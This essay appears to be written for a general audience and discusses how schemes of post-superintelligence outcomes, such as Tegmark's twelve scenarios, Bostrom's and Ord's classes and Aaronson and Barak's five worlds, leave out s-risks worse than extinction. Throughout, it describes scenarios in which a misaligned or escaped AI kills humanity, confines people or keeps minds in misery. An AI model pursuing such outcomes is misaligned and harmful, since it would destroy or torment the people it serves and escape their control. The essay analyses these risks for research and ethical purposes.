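# Adding outcomes worse than extinction to schemes of what follows superintelligent AI

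## What AI outcome schemes are and where extinction sits in them

An AI outcome scheme is a list, matrix or scale that sorts the possible futures after advanced AI so that people can compare them. A short one might list a flourishing future, a disappointing one and human extinction, while longer ones have a dozen or more entries. Most entries describe what follows superintelligence, meaning AI with general intelligence far beyond the human level, though some schemes also include futures in which nobody ever builds it.

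The simplest use of a scheme is to compare the futures it lists and decide which one you would want. A forecaster also gives each future a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Someone choosing a strategy, such as a government deciding whether to ban a line of research, needs both the ranking and the probabilities, to judge which futures the choice makes more likely and how much better or worse they are than the ones it makes less likely.

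Such lists usually treat human extinction as the worst case, but some futures would be worse. An AI could create vast populations of minds that suffer, or keep people alive in lasting misery. If a scheme has no entry for these futures, its users have to leave them out or count them as a milder outcome, and either choice can change which strategy looks best.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The fifth chapter of *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), describes twelve "AI aftermath scenarios", a list long and concrete enough to serve as an example throughout. Tegmark warns that the list is not exhaustive, but says he chose it to span the range of possibilities. His closing summary sorts the scenarios into three groups: those where humans and superintelligence coexist, those where something prevents superintelligence, and those where humans go extinct.

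| Group | Scenario | What happens | Suffering that the chapter mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live side by side under property rights | Poverty and violence persist; a person may legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy |
| Coexistence | Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Very little; many lives feel pleasant but meaningless |
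| Coexistence | Protector god | A hidden AI nudges events to make humans happier | The AI lets some preventable suffering happen so as to stay hidden |
| Coexistence | Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use its inventions | The controllers may brutalise other humans; the AI itself may suffer |
| Coexistence | Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans around | The humans feel like zoo animals and lament their fate |
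| Prevention | Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and share a guaranteed income; nobody has built superintelligence | People treat the robots that do the work as slaves |
| Prevention | Gatekeeper | An AI blocks any rival superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can | The AI would not stop humans from causing great suffering |
| Prevention | 1984 | A human-run surveillance state bans some AI research for good | Freethinkers who speak up do not last long |
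| Prevention | Reversion | Humanity returns to early medieval technology | An engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million |
| Extinction | Conquerors | AI kills all humans | None beyond the killing |
| Extinction | Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy heirs | None; the last generations live very well |
| Extinction | Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out before anyone builds superintelligence | War, hunger and cold on the way to extinction |

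Tegmark does not rank the twelve scenarios, but says he is curious how readers would. He found no consensus among his friends and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, also asked the public about the list. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the first 14,866 responses to a questionnaire that accompanied the book. One question asked which scenario people preferred.

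Most readers would probably choose the worst outcome from the same few scenarios. Everyone dies in conquerors and self-destruction, and 1984 is a permanent police state. Descendants also ends in human extinction, though a gentle one, and reversion begins with most people being killed. The zookeeper holds humans captive, though Tegmark lists it among the scenarios in which a "friendly" AI chooses to live with humans. None of the twelve scenarios centers on mass suffering.

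Tegmark does consider suffering, as the last column of the table shows. In the libertarian utopia, he imagines a vindictive psychopath who tortures an uploaded copy of his enemy in a virtual world, with pain more intense and longer-lasting than any biological body could undergo. In the enslaved god scenario, he asks whether a conscious AI would experience its confinement as solitary imprisonment, and he borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "mind crime" for making such an AI suffer. But he treats this suffering as a drawback of scenarios that he defines by other features. A libertarian utopia with one tortured copy would go in the same row as one with a trillion, even though Tegmark notes how easily software minds can duplicate themselves.

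The short version of the scheme, *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), gives each scenario a sentence or two and omits most of the drawbacks. The only traces of suffering left are the lament of the humans kept like zoo animals and a remark that the enslaved god's technology "can be used for good or bad". The survey page offered respondents this cheat sheet as the quick way to learn the twelve options.

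Tegmark does at one point name a worst case, in which an AI with no consciousness breaks free and eliminates humanity. He writes that this would arguably be "the worst scenario imaginable", because nobody would be left to experience the universe. In his view, conscious experience gives the universe its meaning, so a cosmos of unconscious machines would be a huge waste of space however fine the machines. This is a respectable view of what extinction would destroy, but it ranks no outcome below a universe without consciousness.

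### The terms

The zero point is the value that a scheme's user gives to a world without minds that can fare well or badly. Futures better than that have positive value, and worse ones have negative value. Tegmark's unconscious universe has zero value. A *tier below extinction* is a class of outcomes with negative value, and Tegmark's scheme has none.

Extinction can be an enormous loss even on a scale that puts it at zero and other outcomes below it. Tegmark asks how much worse it would be to kill 100% of humans than 90%, and rejects the answer "10% worse" because extinction would also prevent the lives of all the descendants who might have lived over perhaps billions of years.

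*Extinction* here means the death of all humans, with nothing of positive or negative value following unless the text says otherwise. The exception is needed because very different things follow extinction in Tegmark's three extinction scenarios. Self-destruction leaves nothing behind, while conquerors might build a civilisation that humans would have admired or spend eternity on something banal. Tegmark observes that over the billions of years ahead, the conquerors and descendants scenarios differ only in how the last human generations live and what they believe will come after them. *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2019) points out that outcomes in which humans go extinct could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain, and this is the point that matters most for the worst outcomes in a scheme.

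A *misaligned AI* pursues goals its makers did not intend, but it need not be malicious. Tegmark's fictional AI Prometheus, which takes over the world in the fourth chapter, harms people because it is competent and does not fully share their goals. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which kills humans because it can use their atoms. A universe full of paperclips has since become shorthand for a future that contains nothing anyone would value.

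An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Bostrom's original definition, in *Existential Risks*, covers outcomes that annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Because the loss must be permanent, Bostrom counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover, whereas a 1984 state that never ended could qualify without killing everyone. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives another reason not to equate the term with extinction. Humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early.

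Both halves of Bostrom's definition concern potential that humanity loses. Neither half separates a future that is merely empty from one full of pain, and for that purpose writers introduced the term *s-risk*, short for suffering risk: a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference page on a forum where people discuss AI risk, crosses this idea with extinction and gets four cases:

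- A misaligned AI wipes out humans, and that is all.
- A misaligned AI wipes out humans and then simulates many alien civilisations that suffer.
- A misaligned AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering, an example the page classes as a non-extinction risk.
- A misaligned AI keeps humans as pets, which limits their growth without causing immense suffering.

Tegmark's "conquerors" scenario matches the first case, and his "zookeeper" scenario matches the last. None of his twelve scenarios matches the two cases with suffering. Knowing whether humans survive therefore gives very little information about how much suffering a future holds.

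In the second case, and probably the third, the victims would be *digital minds*, which are computer-based systems with experiences that can be good or bad for them. Tegmark's uploads, human minds running as software, are one kind. Nobody knows whether other kinds are possible or likely. Tegmark reports the AI researcher Jeff Hawkins's argument that the first superhuman machines will lack emotions by default, because machines without them are simpler and cheaper to build. But he also raises the possibility that any highly intelligent system with a goal will have preferences that give its existence value and meaning. People also disagree about how much such experiences would count. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argues that an interest in avoiding suffering should count for more or less depending on the moral status of whoever has it. If no digital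 system can suffer, or if its suffering counts for little, s-risks are much smaller, though humans and animals could still be victims.

The last of these terms comes from *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, by the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A *hyperexistential catastrophe* is an AI outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The paperclip universe is about as close to the zero point as a vivid example can be, so the term in effect covers AI outcomes below zero. EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* treats the two terms as synonyms but uses a narrower definition, under which the catastrophe must both destroy humanity's long-term potential and create negative value on an astronomical scale. An outcome in which an AI kept a few thousand people in agony on one planet would plausibly meet Yudkowsky's definition but not the forum's.

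Writers often treat s-risks and hyperexistential catastrophes as the same thing. According to LessWrong, all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential, because a universe filled with severe suffering would likely be worse than death. That is fair if the universe contains nothing else, but the definition of an s-risk counts suffering without subtracting happiness. If one mind in a thousand suffered badly in a galaxy-wide civilisation and the rest flourished, there could be far more suffering than Earth has ever held, and many people would still prefer that civilisation to an empty galaxy. So not every s-risk belongs below extinction, and a scheme needs a test for which ones do.

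### Why the bottom of the scale matters for decisions

People commonly compare strategies by *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A strategy with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 50% chance of one worth 0 has an expected value of 50. Much of the case for working on existential risk is based on expected value. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

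Suppose a plan moves some probability *p* from extinction to another outcome X. Expected value then changes by *p* × (value of X − value of extinction). If extinction has the lowest value in the scheme, this change cannot be negative, whatever X is. So a plan that makes extinction less likely without making any other outcome less likely will never appear to lower expected value, simply because the scheme includes no outcome worse than extinction.

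In an invented example, a flourishing future is worth 100, captivity 10 and extinction 0. A plan cuts the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. Eight of those points go to flourishing, and two go to a future in which an AI keeps huge numbers of minds in misery. An analyst whose scheme has no row for that future might file it under captivity, the nearest match, and score the plan as a gain of 8 + 0.2 = 8.2. If she adds a row for the misery and values it at −500, the same plan scores 8 − 10, a loss of 2. At −300 it would be a gain of 2, so adding a tier below extinction does not settle whether the plan is worthwhile, and she also has to judge how bad the misery would be.

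Real proposals can guard against extinction and still lead to captivity. Tegmark describes a second route to the zookeeper scenario, in which designers build an AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, and the AI does so by confining them to a zoo-like "happiness factory" with virtual reality and recreational drugs. The captives are at least healthy and entertained. A cruder instruction, to keep a billion humans alive, would guard against extinction just as well but permit a much worse outcome that none of the twelve scenarios covers.

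The floor also affects a choice that Tegmark discusses. One way to avoid making AIs suffer is to build only AIs that have no experiences, which he calls the zombie solution. He judges this a risky gamble, because a zombie that escaped and killed everyone would leave an unconscious universe, his worst case. That judgment makes sense if the scale ends at emptiness, since a conscious AI that escaped would at least leave somebody to experience something. But if the scale goes lower, whoever remained might be in torment, while an escaped zombie would leave a world worth zero, provided it never created conscious minds. The zombie solution might still be the wrong choice, since it also rules out a universe of happy successors, but its "huge downside" would no longer be the biggest one possible.

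How much all this should influence someone depends partly on their values. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group mainly concerned with s-risks, writes in *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy* that some value systems imply that work against astronomical suffering is likely more promising than work that mainly reduces extinction risk. Other value systems give suffering less weight relative to the good a surviving civilisation could do.

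Anyone who wants to fix a scheme first has to decide which outcomes count as worse than extinction, then check whether the scheme leaves them out. The next step is to read carefully the surveys and forecasts built on similar lists. After that, they need to identify the routes by which such outcomes could come about. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni sorts these into unintended consequences of large-scale goals, intentional harm by powerful beings, and processes that involve no agent. Once they have at least rough estimates of each route's likelihood and severity, they can recalculate which strategies are best.

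## Deciding which outcomes are worse than extinction

Deciding which outcomes are worse than extinction requires a precise zero point. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. It uses gambles to define the values in between, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. The essay is about good futures, but the method also works below zero, since a future has negative value if certain extinction would be better.

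Moorhouse and MacAskill give 0 only to an extinction that leaves no "morally valuable successor", but how people die matters too. *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova 2026) separates the value of extinction itself from the value of the process that leads to it, which depends on factors such as how much people suffer and whether they consent. In one of Akova's scenarios, a misaligned AI kills billions of people in agony. In another, the survivors of an ecological collapse agree to die painlessly together. Both leave the world equally empty, so it would be confusing to give them different zero points. A simple convention is to set zero at everyone painlessly ceasing to exist in the near future, and to count any agony along the way against the scenario that contains it. A violent extinction then scores somewhat below zero but should still be classed as extinction.

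Vinding (2023), in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, notes that people may see the absence of sentience as bad, as neutral or as good as can be, and that their priorities will tend to depend on which view they hold. As a classical utilitarian, Vinding once found the absence of sentience tragic. That view is compatible with scoring an empty world at zero, since "tragic" can simply mean that something far better was possible. But if an empty world is as good as can be, no future scores above zero, and any future with suffering in it ranks below extinction.

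Scores close to zero are easy to misread. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be far better than the world today. Likewise, a hell confined to one planet might score −0.00001 on a scale set by whole galaxies, and rounding that score to zero would make it look no worse than extinction.

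### Three tests

The *total-value test* follows from the definition of the zero point. A future is worse than extinction if everything bad in it outweighs everything good, including whatever happens after humans are gone. This comparison requires an exchange rate, which is the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Two people who use different rates can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is worse than extinction.

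A future fails the more familiar *existing-person test* if living on would be worse for the people in it than dying. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that civilisations can suffer fates worse than extinction, much as individuals can suffer fates worse than death. They cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed worse than death. The patients were judging imagined conditions, and people may cope better than they expect. Sotala and Gloor add that some people with severe conditions do choose euthanasia where it is legal.

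This evidence supports the claim that some lives are worse than death, but it doesn't apply well to extinction. Few people would say humanity should end if everyone needed a feeding tube. Someone who would rather die than live in a certain condition may also want their children to live, and extinction rules that out. The test also makes sense only for people who already exist. For a mind that an AI has yet to create, the alternative is never existing, which is different from dying.

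The *amount test* counts only suffering. The term s-risk includes this test, usually with all suffering on Earth so far as the threshold. Althaus and Gloor instead compare the suffering with how much we should expect in the future and could do something about. If we expected 10^30 miserable lives that we could prevent, an event that added another 10^20 would be insignificant by their threshold, even though it might far exceed the usual one. An outcome can pass either threshold without being worse than extinction.

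### Astronomical suffering in a good future

Althaus and Gloor give an example that separates the amount test from the total-value test. In a future with 10^35 happy individuals, an event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. That is over a thousand trillion times the number of humans alive today, so the event is clearly an s-risk. But there are still ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, and Althaus and Gloor conclude that the event is not an existential catastrophe. On the total-value test, this future is worse than extinction only if one unhappy being outweighs ten billion happy ones.

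Some people treat value as bounded, so that each extra happy being adds less as the total approaches a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways of doing this. Suppose a future has 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, and the limits are low enough that 10^25 beings would nearly reach either the ceiling for good or the floor for bad. If you subtract the unhappy beings from the happy ones first, you still have almost exactly 10^35, and the future is close to the best possible. If you cap the good and the bad separately and then add them, the good comes to almost +1 and the bad to almost −1, so they roughly cancel. The future is then about as good as extinction, and any extra weight on suffering would make it worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate method more natural. Anyone who uses it should be much more worried about a suffering minority than the ratio of ten billion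 to one would suggest.

Sotala and Gloor grade suffering outcomes more finely. They use a simple calculus in which a predominantly happy life counts as +1, never existing as 0 and a predominantly unhappy life as −1:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population at some point in time suffers horribly, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
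- In a *net suffering outcome*, there are more unhappy lives than happy ones at some point in time.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, there are more unhappy lives than happy ones over all the people who will ever live.

Suppose 6 billion of 10 billion people are miserable for a century, and then only 1 billion of 10 billion are miserable in each of the next thousand centuries. The bad century is a net suffering outcome, but the history as a whole contains about nine times as many happy lives as unhappy ones. Ending humanity during that century would prevent far more happy lives than unhappy ones. So on this calculus, only outcomes of the pan-generational grade are reliably worse than extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala says that classical utilitarians would find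 net suffering outcomes worse than extinction. The paper makes the more careful claim that they might accept such an outcome for the sake of happier generations later.

Even the pan-generational grade is only a rough guide to total value, because the calculus counts how many people are happy or unhappy and ignores how strongly they feel it. The total is negative if 51% of people are slightly unhappy and 49% are ecstatic, but positive if 49% are in agony and 51% are barely content. Most people would surely rank those two futures the other way round.

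The four cases from LessWrong, which are based on whether there is extinction and whether there is suffering, have a similar limitation. In a grid of these cases, futures of very different value share a cell. Each cell in the table below gives LessWrong's example first, then another future that would belong there.

| | Humans go extinct | Humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | A misaligned AI simulates many suffering alien civilisations. *Also here:* AI successors who mostly flourish, with a huge suffering minority | A misaligned AI fills the universe with severe suffering. *Also here:* Althaus and Gloor's 10^35 happy and 10^25 unhappy beings |
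| **No astronomical suffering** | A misaligned AI wipes out humans. *Also here:* AI successors who all flourish | A misaligned AI keeps humans as pets. *Also here:* a flourishing human civilisation |

The top row corresponds to the amount test. To tell which futures in that row are worse than extinction, you need to know what else they contain and how much those things matter.

### How the answer depends on ethics

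Classical utilitarians judge a future by its happiness minus its suffering, weighted equally, so 10^20 miserable lives are exactly as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good. They treat everyone's welfare impartially, and their theory gives every future a definite value. It also explains why, as Tegmark argued, killing everyone would be far more than 10% worse than killing 90%. Classical utilitarianism is a *further-loss view*, which holds that being extinct is bad because of everything that never happens, in addition to the pain and death involved in going extinct. Many people who are not utilitarians also hold further-loss views, including people who mainly want art or science to continue.

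The loss is large only if the future would have been good. If extinction prevents a permanent hell, there is no loss to mourn.

The problem with the utilitarian version is that it permits terrible suffering if enough people elsewhere are happy. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala imagines one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. A classical utilitarian would prefer to have no suffering galaxy, but would accept it to get the other 500, even though the people in pain gain nothing from the happiness elsewhere.

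People with suffering-focused views give suffering great weight, but they disagree about how much, and the differences affect where futures go in a scheme. Prioritarians think a benefit is more valuable the worse off the person who receives it is. That raises the weight of suffering, but only an extreme version would imply that one unhappy being outweighs ten billion happy ones. A stronger position is that no quantity of happiness can counterbalance torture. The philosopher David Pearce appeals to this intuition when he says that no amount of fun could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. If he is right, 500 happy galaxies cannot make up for one galaxy of suffering, and neither could 500 million. Others, in the Epicurean and Buddhist traditions, see happiness as the absence of suffering. On that view, pleasure is valuable because it relieves craving, and creating new happy beings achieves nothing,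 since they craved nothing before they existed.

Some people conclude that it would be better if humanity did not exist, a position known as *pro-extinctionism*. The philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that a world without people has an advantage over ours and no corresponding disadvantage. Benatar and most other pro-extinctionists oppose killing anyone, and would prefer that humanity die out by not having children.

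In line with the asymmetry, most people feel a duty not to create a child who would live in agony, and few feel an equally strong duty to create a happy one. But Benatar's conclusion conflicts with the judgment of the many people who are glad to be alive. The view that nothing can outweigh torture has the awkward implication that one tortured person would make an otherwise perfect galaxy worse than an empty one. Sotala, who sympathises with this intuition, acknowledges that there are good arguments against it and recommends an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Users who hold the stronger suffering-focused views need several tiers below extinction, because they would put the present world and nearly every realistic future there, and a single tier would not separate hells from ordinary life.

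Person-affecting views instead hold that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. On these views, helping people who exist is good, but creating extra happy people is not, because those people would have missed nothing if they had never existed. This leads naturally to an *equivalence view* of extinction, which holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved. On this view, nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

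Person-affecting views have difficulty with the creation of miserable minds. On the strictest version, a simulated mind that suffers throughout its existence is no worse off than it would otherwise have been, because it would not have existed. It seems to follow that an AI could create trillions of such minds without making anything worse. Hardly anyone will accept that, so supporters usually add an asymmetry of their own, on which existing and being badly off is bad but never being created is not. Sotala and Gloor quote Greaves on how difficult it is to turn neutrality about new people into an acceptable theory. They note that Benatar avoids the difficulty, but only by treating a new life as neutral at best, and bad if it contains any suffering.

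Under person-affecting views with an asymmetry, the future in Althaus and Gloor's example is worse than extinction if all the beings in it are new, because the 10^35 happy ones count for nothing and the 10^25 unhappy ones count against it. Someone who started out caring only about making existing people's lives better therefore ends up agreeing with Pearce.

Sotala doubts that anyone will resolve these disagreements to everybody's satisfaction, and suspects that many of them rest on intuitions shaped by genes or upbringing. I see no reason for someone building a scheme to wait for a resolution. They need only state which weights their ranking assumes and what would change the ranking.

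### Five borderline cases

The table applies the three tests to futures that people might reasonably judge either better or worse than extinction. "Better" and "worse" in the table are relative to extinction.

| Future | Total value | Existing person's view | Amount of suffering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans kept as pets | Better, if their lives are mostly good | Better, unless they are miserable and cannot die | Not astronomical |
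| Permanent surveillance state | Depends on how many people it torments | Better for most people, worse for its victims | Astronomical only if the state is vast or lasts extremely long |
| Humans extinct, flourishing AI successors | Much better, if the AIs are conscious | Same as extinction | Not astronomical |
| Humans extinct, suffering simulations | Worse, unless happy minds outweigh them | Same as extinction | Astronomical, if there are enough of them |
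| Vast happy civilisation with a suffering minority | Better, unless suffering has an enormous weight | Better for nearly everyone, worse for the minority | Astronomical |

The pets are the easiest case, because a healthy captive with friends and enough to eat would probably still choose to live, even though captivity would be a terrible end to human ambitions. The main exception is that this outcome could be worse than extinction on *critical-level views*, which hold that a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and subtracts value if it falls short. Billions of mildly pleasant lives could then have negative total value, even though every pet would rather live than die.

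Suppose the surveillance state rules 10 billion people for a billion years, and each of them lives for 100 years. That makes 10^17 lives. If the state torments one person in a thousand, it will have 10^14 victims, about a thousand times the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived. The usual threshold for "astronomical" suffering may be far higher, because it is all suffering on Earth, including hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering. If the other 999 people in each thousand have lives that are good on balance, the state is worse than extinction in total value only if one tormented life outweighs all of theirs. A state that made most people's lives miserable would be worse than extinction even without giving extra weight to suffering.

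The two cases in which humans go extinct show why the existing-person test is not enough. Every human is dead in both, so the two are equally bad for people alive today, but one contains a flourishing civilisation and the other contains minds in torment. We could also ask whether the simulated minds would be better off dead, but then the test would no longer be about what happens to existing people. It also matters whether successors are the same people as the humans they replace. In a scenario that Akova calls "Migration to Digital Heavens", everyone voluntarily uploads their mind to a world of endless happiness, and biological humanity ends. If the uploads are the same people, this can be an improvement even on a narrow person-affecting view. If they are new people, it can be an improvement only on some wider versions, which let the welfare of the new people substitute for that of the old.

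Reasonable people will disagree most about the future in which a minority suffers. A classical utilitarian would put it near the top of a scheme, and someone who thinks nothing can outweigh torture would put it below extinction, though neither is wrong about the facts.

If a scheme feeds into expected-value calculations, the total-value test should decide which outcomes rank below extinction, because the calculations need a positive or negative value for each outcome. It also helps to mark separately which futures contain astronomical suffering, wherever they rank, so that a user who gives suffering more weight can find the rows that need to move without rebuilding the scheme.

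## Checking whether a published scheme has anything below extinction

Four questions are usually enough to find out whether a published scheme has a tier below extinction.

1. *What is the lowest category?* Go by the definition, because the name can mislead. "Dystopia" sounds worse than extinction, but some writers use it for any world that falls far short of what it could have been.
2. *Where would a future full of suffering minds go?* It helps to try two test cases. In the first, an AI keeps billions of people alive in misery. In the second, it kills everyone and then runs simulations full of minds that suffer.
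3. *Do minds other than human ones count?* If only humans count, the second test case is just extinction.
4. *Does the author rank the categories or only list them?* The ranking has to be by value. Some authors order their entries by probability, which looks much the same on the page.

There are four possible results:

- *Absent*: no category fits. Tegmark's twelve scenarios give this result for the first test case.
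- *Folded*: a category covers the future, but it also covers others that are no worse than extinction. If a forecaster gives that category 20%, you can't tell how much of the 20% is below zero.
- *Listed but not ranked*: the future has its own entry, but the author doesn't say whether it is better or worse than extinction.
- *Present and ranked*: the future has its own category, and the author puts it below extinction.

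How much work a scheme needs before you can use it in an expected-value calculation depends on the result. If the tier is absent, you have to add a row and take its probability from the other rows. If the tier is folded into another category, you have to split that category, and any existing forecast for it is of little use until the forecaster splits it too. If the list is unranked, it already has the right rows and you only have to add values. A scheme can also get different results for the two test cases, usually because its author was thinking only about whether humans survive.

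### Bostrom and Ord on existential risk

Bostrom begins *Existential Risks* (2002) with a grid of six kinds of risk. Each is personal, local or global, and either endurable or terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. "Terminal" covers more than death. Bostrom's examples are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison for one person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a group. The grid doesn't distinguish between these fates, although some people would choose prison over death and some would choose death over slavery.

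*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the threshold for existential risk so high that mass suffering without extinction doesn't count. This is only partly right, because Bostrom excludes mass suffering only if humanity could recover from it. For our purposes, the problem with Bostrom's scheme is that it puts permanent suffering in the same category as extinction.

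Bostrom next divides existential risks into four classes:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly.
- In a *crunch*, humans survive but never develop into posthumans, whose abilities would far exceed ours.
- In a *shriek*, posthumans do arise, but their world realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value.

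Bostrom lists badly designed superintelligence as a possible cause of both bangs and shrieks. My second test case would be a bang, because everyone dies. The first is a shriek, at least as Moore (2016) reads Bostrom in a popular account of the four classes. Moore's example is a supercomputer whose perpetual rule makes humanity miserable. He compares it to Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer keeps the last few humans alive to torture them. But a pleasant and very dull posthuman world would also be a shriek.

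Bostrom notices that a shriek could have negative value. He imagines an uploaded mind that makes itself superintelligent, takes over and remakes the world to suit its preferences. He adds in a parenthesis that the worst case would be "worse than worthless". He also admits that his definition of a bang assumes "it is not worse to be alive". If it were better not to exist, as the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued, a decision by humanity to die out would not be a disaster. Here Bostrom is considering whether existence in general is worthwhile, and he doesn't define a class of particular futures that would be worse than not existing.

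His four classes also don't form a scale from better to worse. He lists the bangs in rough order of how likely he thinks they are. Moore ranks whimpers by value, calling them "essentially the best-case existential threat scenarios", but that doesn't settle whether shrieks are better or worse than bangs. The result for both test cases is *folded*.

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk prevention replaces the grid with a larger chart. Scope now runs from personal to pan-generational (affecting almost all future generations), and severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A crushing risk causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, so death and lifelong misery still share a category. But the chart also includes a level of severity beyond crushing, labeled "hellish".

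The chart does have a place below extinction, but it gives little detail about what belongs there. The Future of Life Institute opened its 2018 interview with Sotala by asking what a risk would look like if it affected many generations and was hellish in severity, and Sotala spends most of the interview trying to answer.

Severity on this chart measures how badly each victim fares, much like the existing-person test. "Hellish" therefore means that a victim's fate is worse than death, which does not by itself make the future worse than extinction. Suppose one AI keeps a thousand people in hell and lets everyone else flourish, while another kills everyone. The first outcome is worse on severity and the second is worse on scope, so ranking them requires a rule for combining the two. I would still count the chart as *present and ranked*, but note that it ranks by severity alone.

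Readers of more recent work will probably meet Ord's classes most often. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into. Extinction is a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse is a world without civilisation. An unrecoverable dystopia still has a civilisation, but one "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gives the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime takes over the globe and enslaves people. He says this could destroy humanity's potential, as extinction would.

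Taken literally, "little or no value" rules out negative value. But a world of slaves who would rather be dead has negative value, and dystopia is the only one of Ord's classes that could include it. Perhaps he means little or no value compared with the splendid future he thinks we could have. By that standard, a mediocre world and a hellish one both count as almost total losses. That's reasonable if you only want to know which catastrophes to prevent, but it doesn't help if preventing one makes another more likely.

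Ord's finer division doesn't separate them either. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, he distinguishes three types by whether none, some or most of the people in a dystopia want it. His examples of the type that most people want, a *desired dystopia*, include a world that forever fails to recognise some key form of harm and a world where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. The machine world contains no suffering and is worth about zero, but the other world might contain trillions of suffering animals or digital minds whose pain nobody takes seriously, so it could be far below zero.

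*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (MichaelA, 2020) sets out these overlaps. Many unrecoverable dystopias would involve astronomical suffering, for example if a stable global regime kept billions of people in slavery-like conditions for many generations. Some extinctions would too. The first test case therefore falls under dystopia and the second under extinction, but both classes also contain futures with no suffering at all. Ord's scheme is *folded*, and fixing it would require splitting two of its three classes.

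### Schemes written about AI

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, presents a decision tree with three questions. The first is whether progress in AI will fizzle out, the second is whether civilisation will continue in a recognisable form, and the third is whether the outcome is good or bad. If civilisation remains recognisable, the good outcome is "Futurama" and the bad one is "AI-Dystopia", which involves mass surveillance, job losses and worse inequality. If it doesn't, the good outcome is "Singularia", a kind of utopia, and the bad one is "Paperclipalypse", in which AI wipes out humanity.

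The first test case doesn't fit anywhere. It isn't AI-Dystopia, because an AI that kept billions of people in misery would have ended civilisation as we know it, and it isn't Paperclipalypse, because the people are still alive. The second case would count as Paperclipalypse because humans are extinct. The tree would be easy to repair by adding a question at the end of the last branch about whether any minds are left and how they fare.

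*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, grades risks by severity as well as by cause. The scale starts with individual and local harms. Catastrophic risks come next, and affect roughly 10% of the world's population or more but allow humanity to recover. The top grade is existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential, such as extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. This grade would also include both test cases, so the scale is *folded*.

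After the scale, the chapter has two optional notes. One is about *ikigai risks*, or i-risks, in which people are safe and comfortable but lose their sense of purpose because AI is better than them at everything meaningful. (*Ikigai* is Japanese for a reason to live.) The other is about s-risks, which Grey and Segerie illustrate with trillions of artificial minds working in terrible conditions and simulations of evolution whose inhabitants really suffer. They contrast these futures with extinction, which eliminates experience entirely, but they don't explicitly rank one below the other. A reader who skips the notes learns a scale on which nothing is worse than extinction. A reader of both still has to work out that i-risks are much milder than extinction and that s-risks may be much worse.

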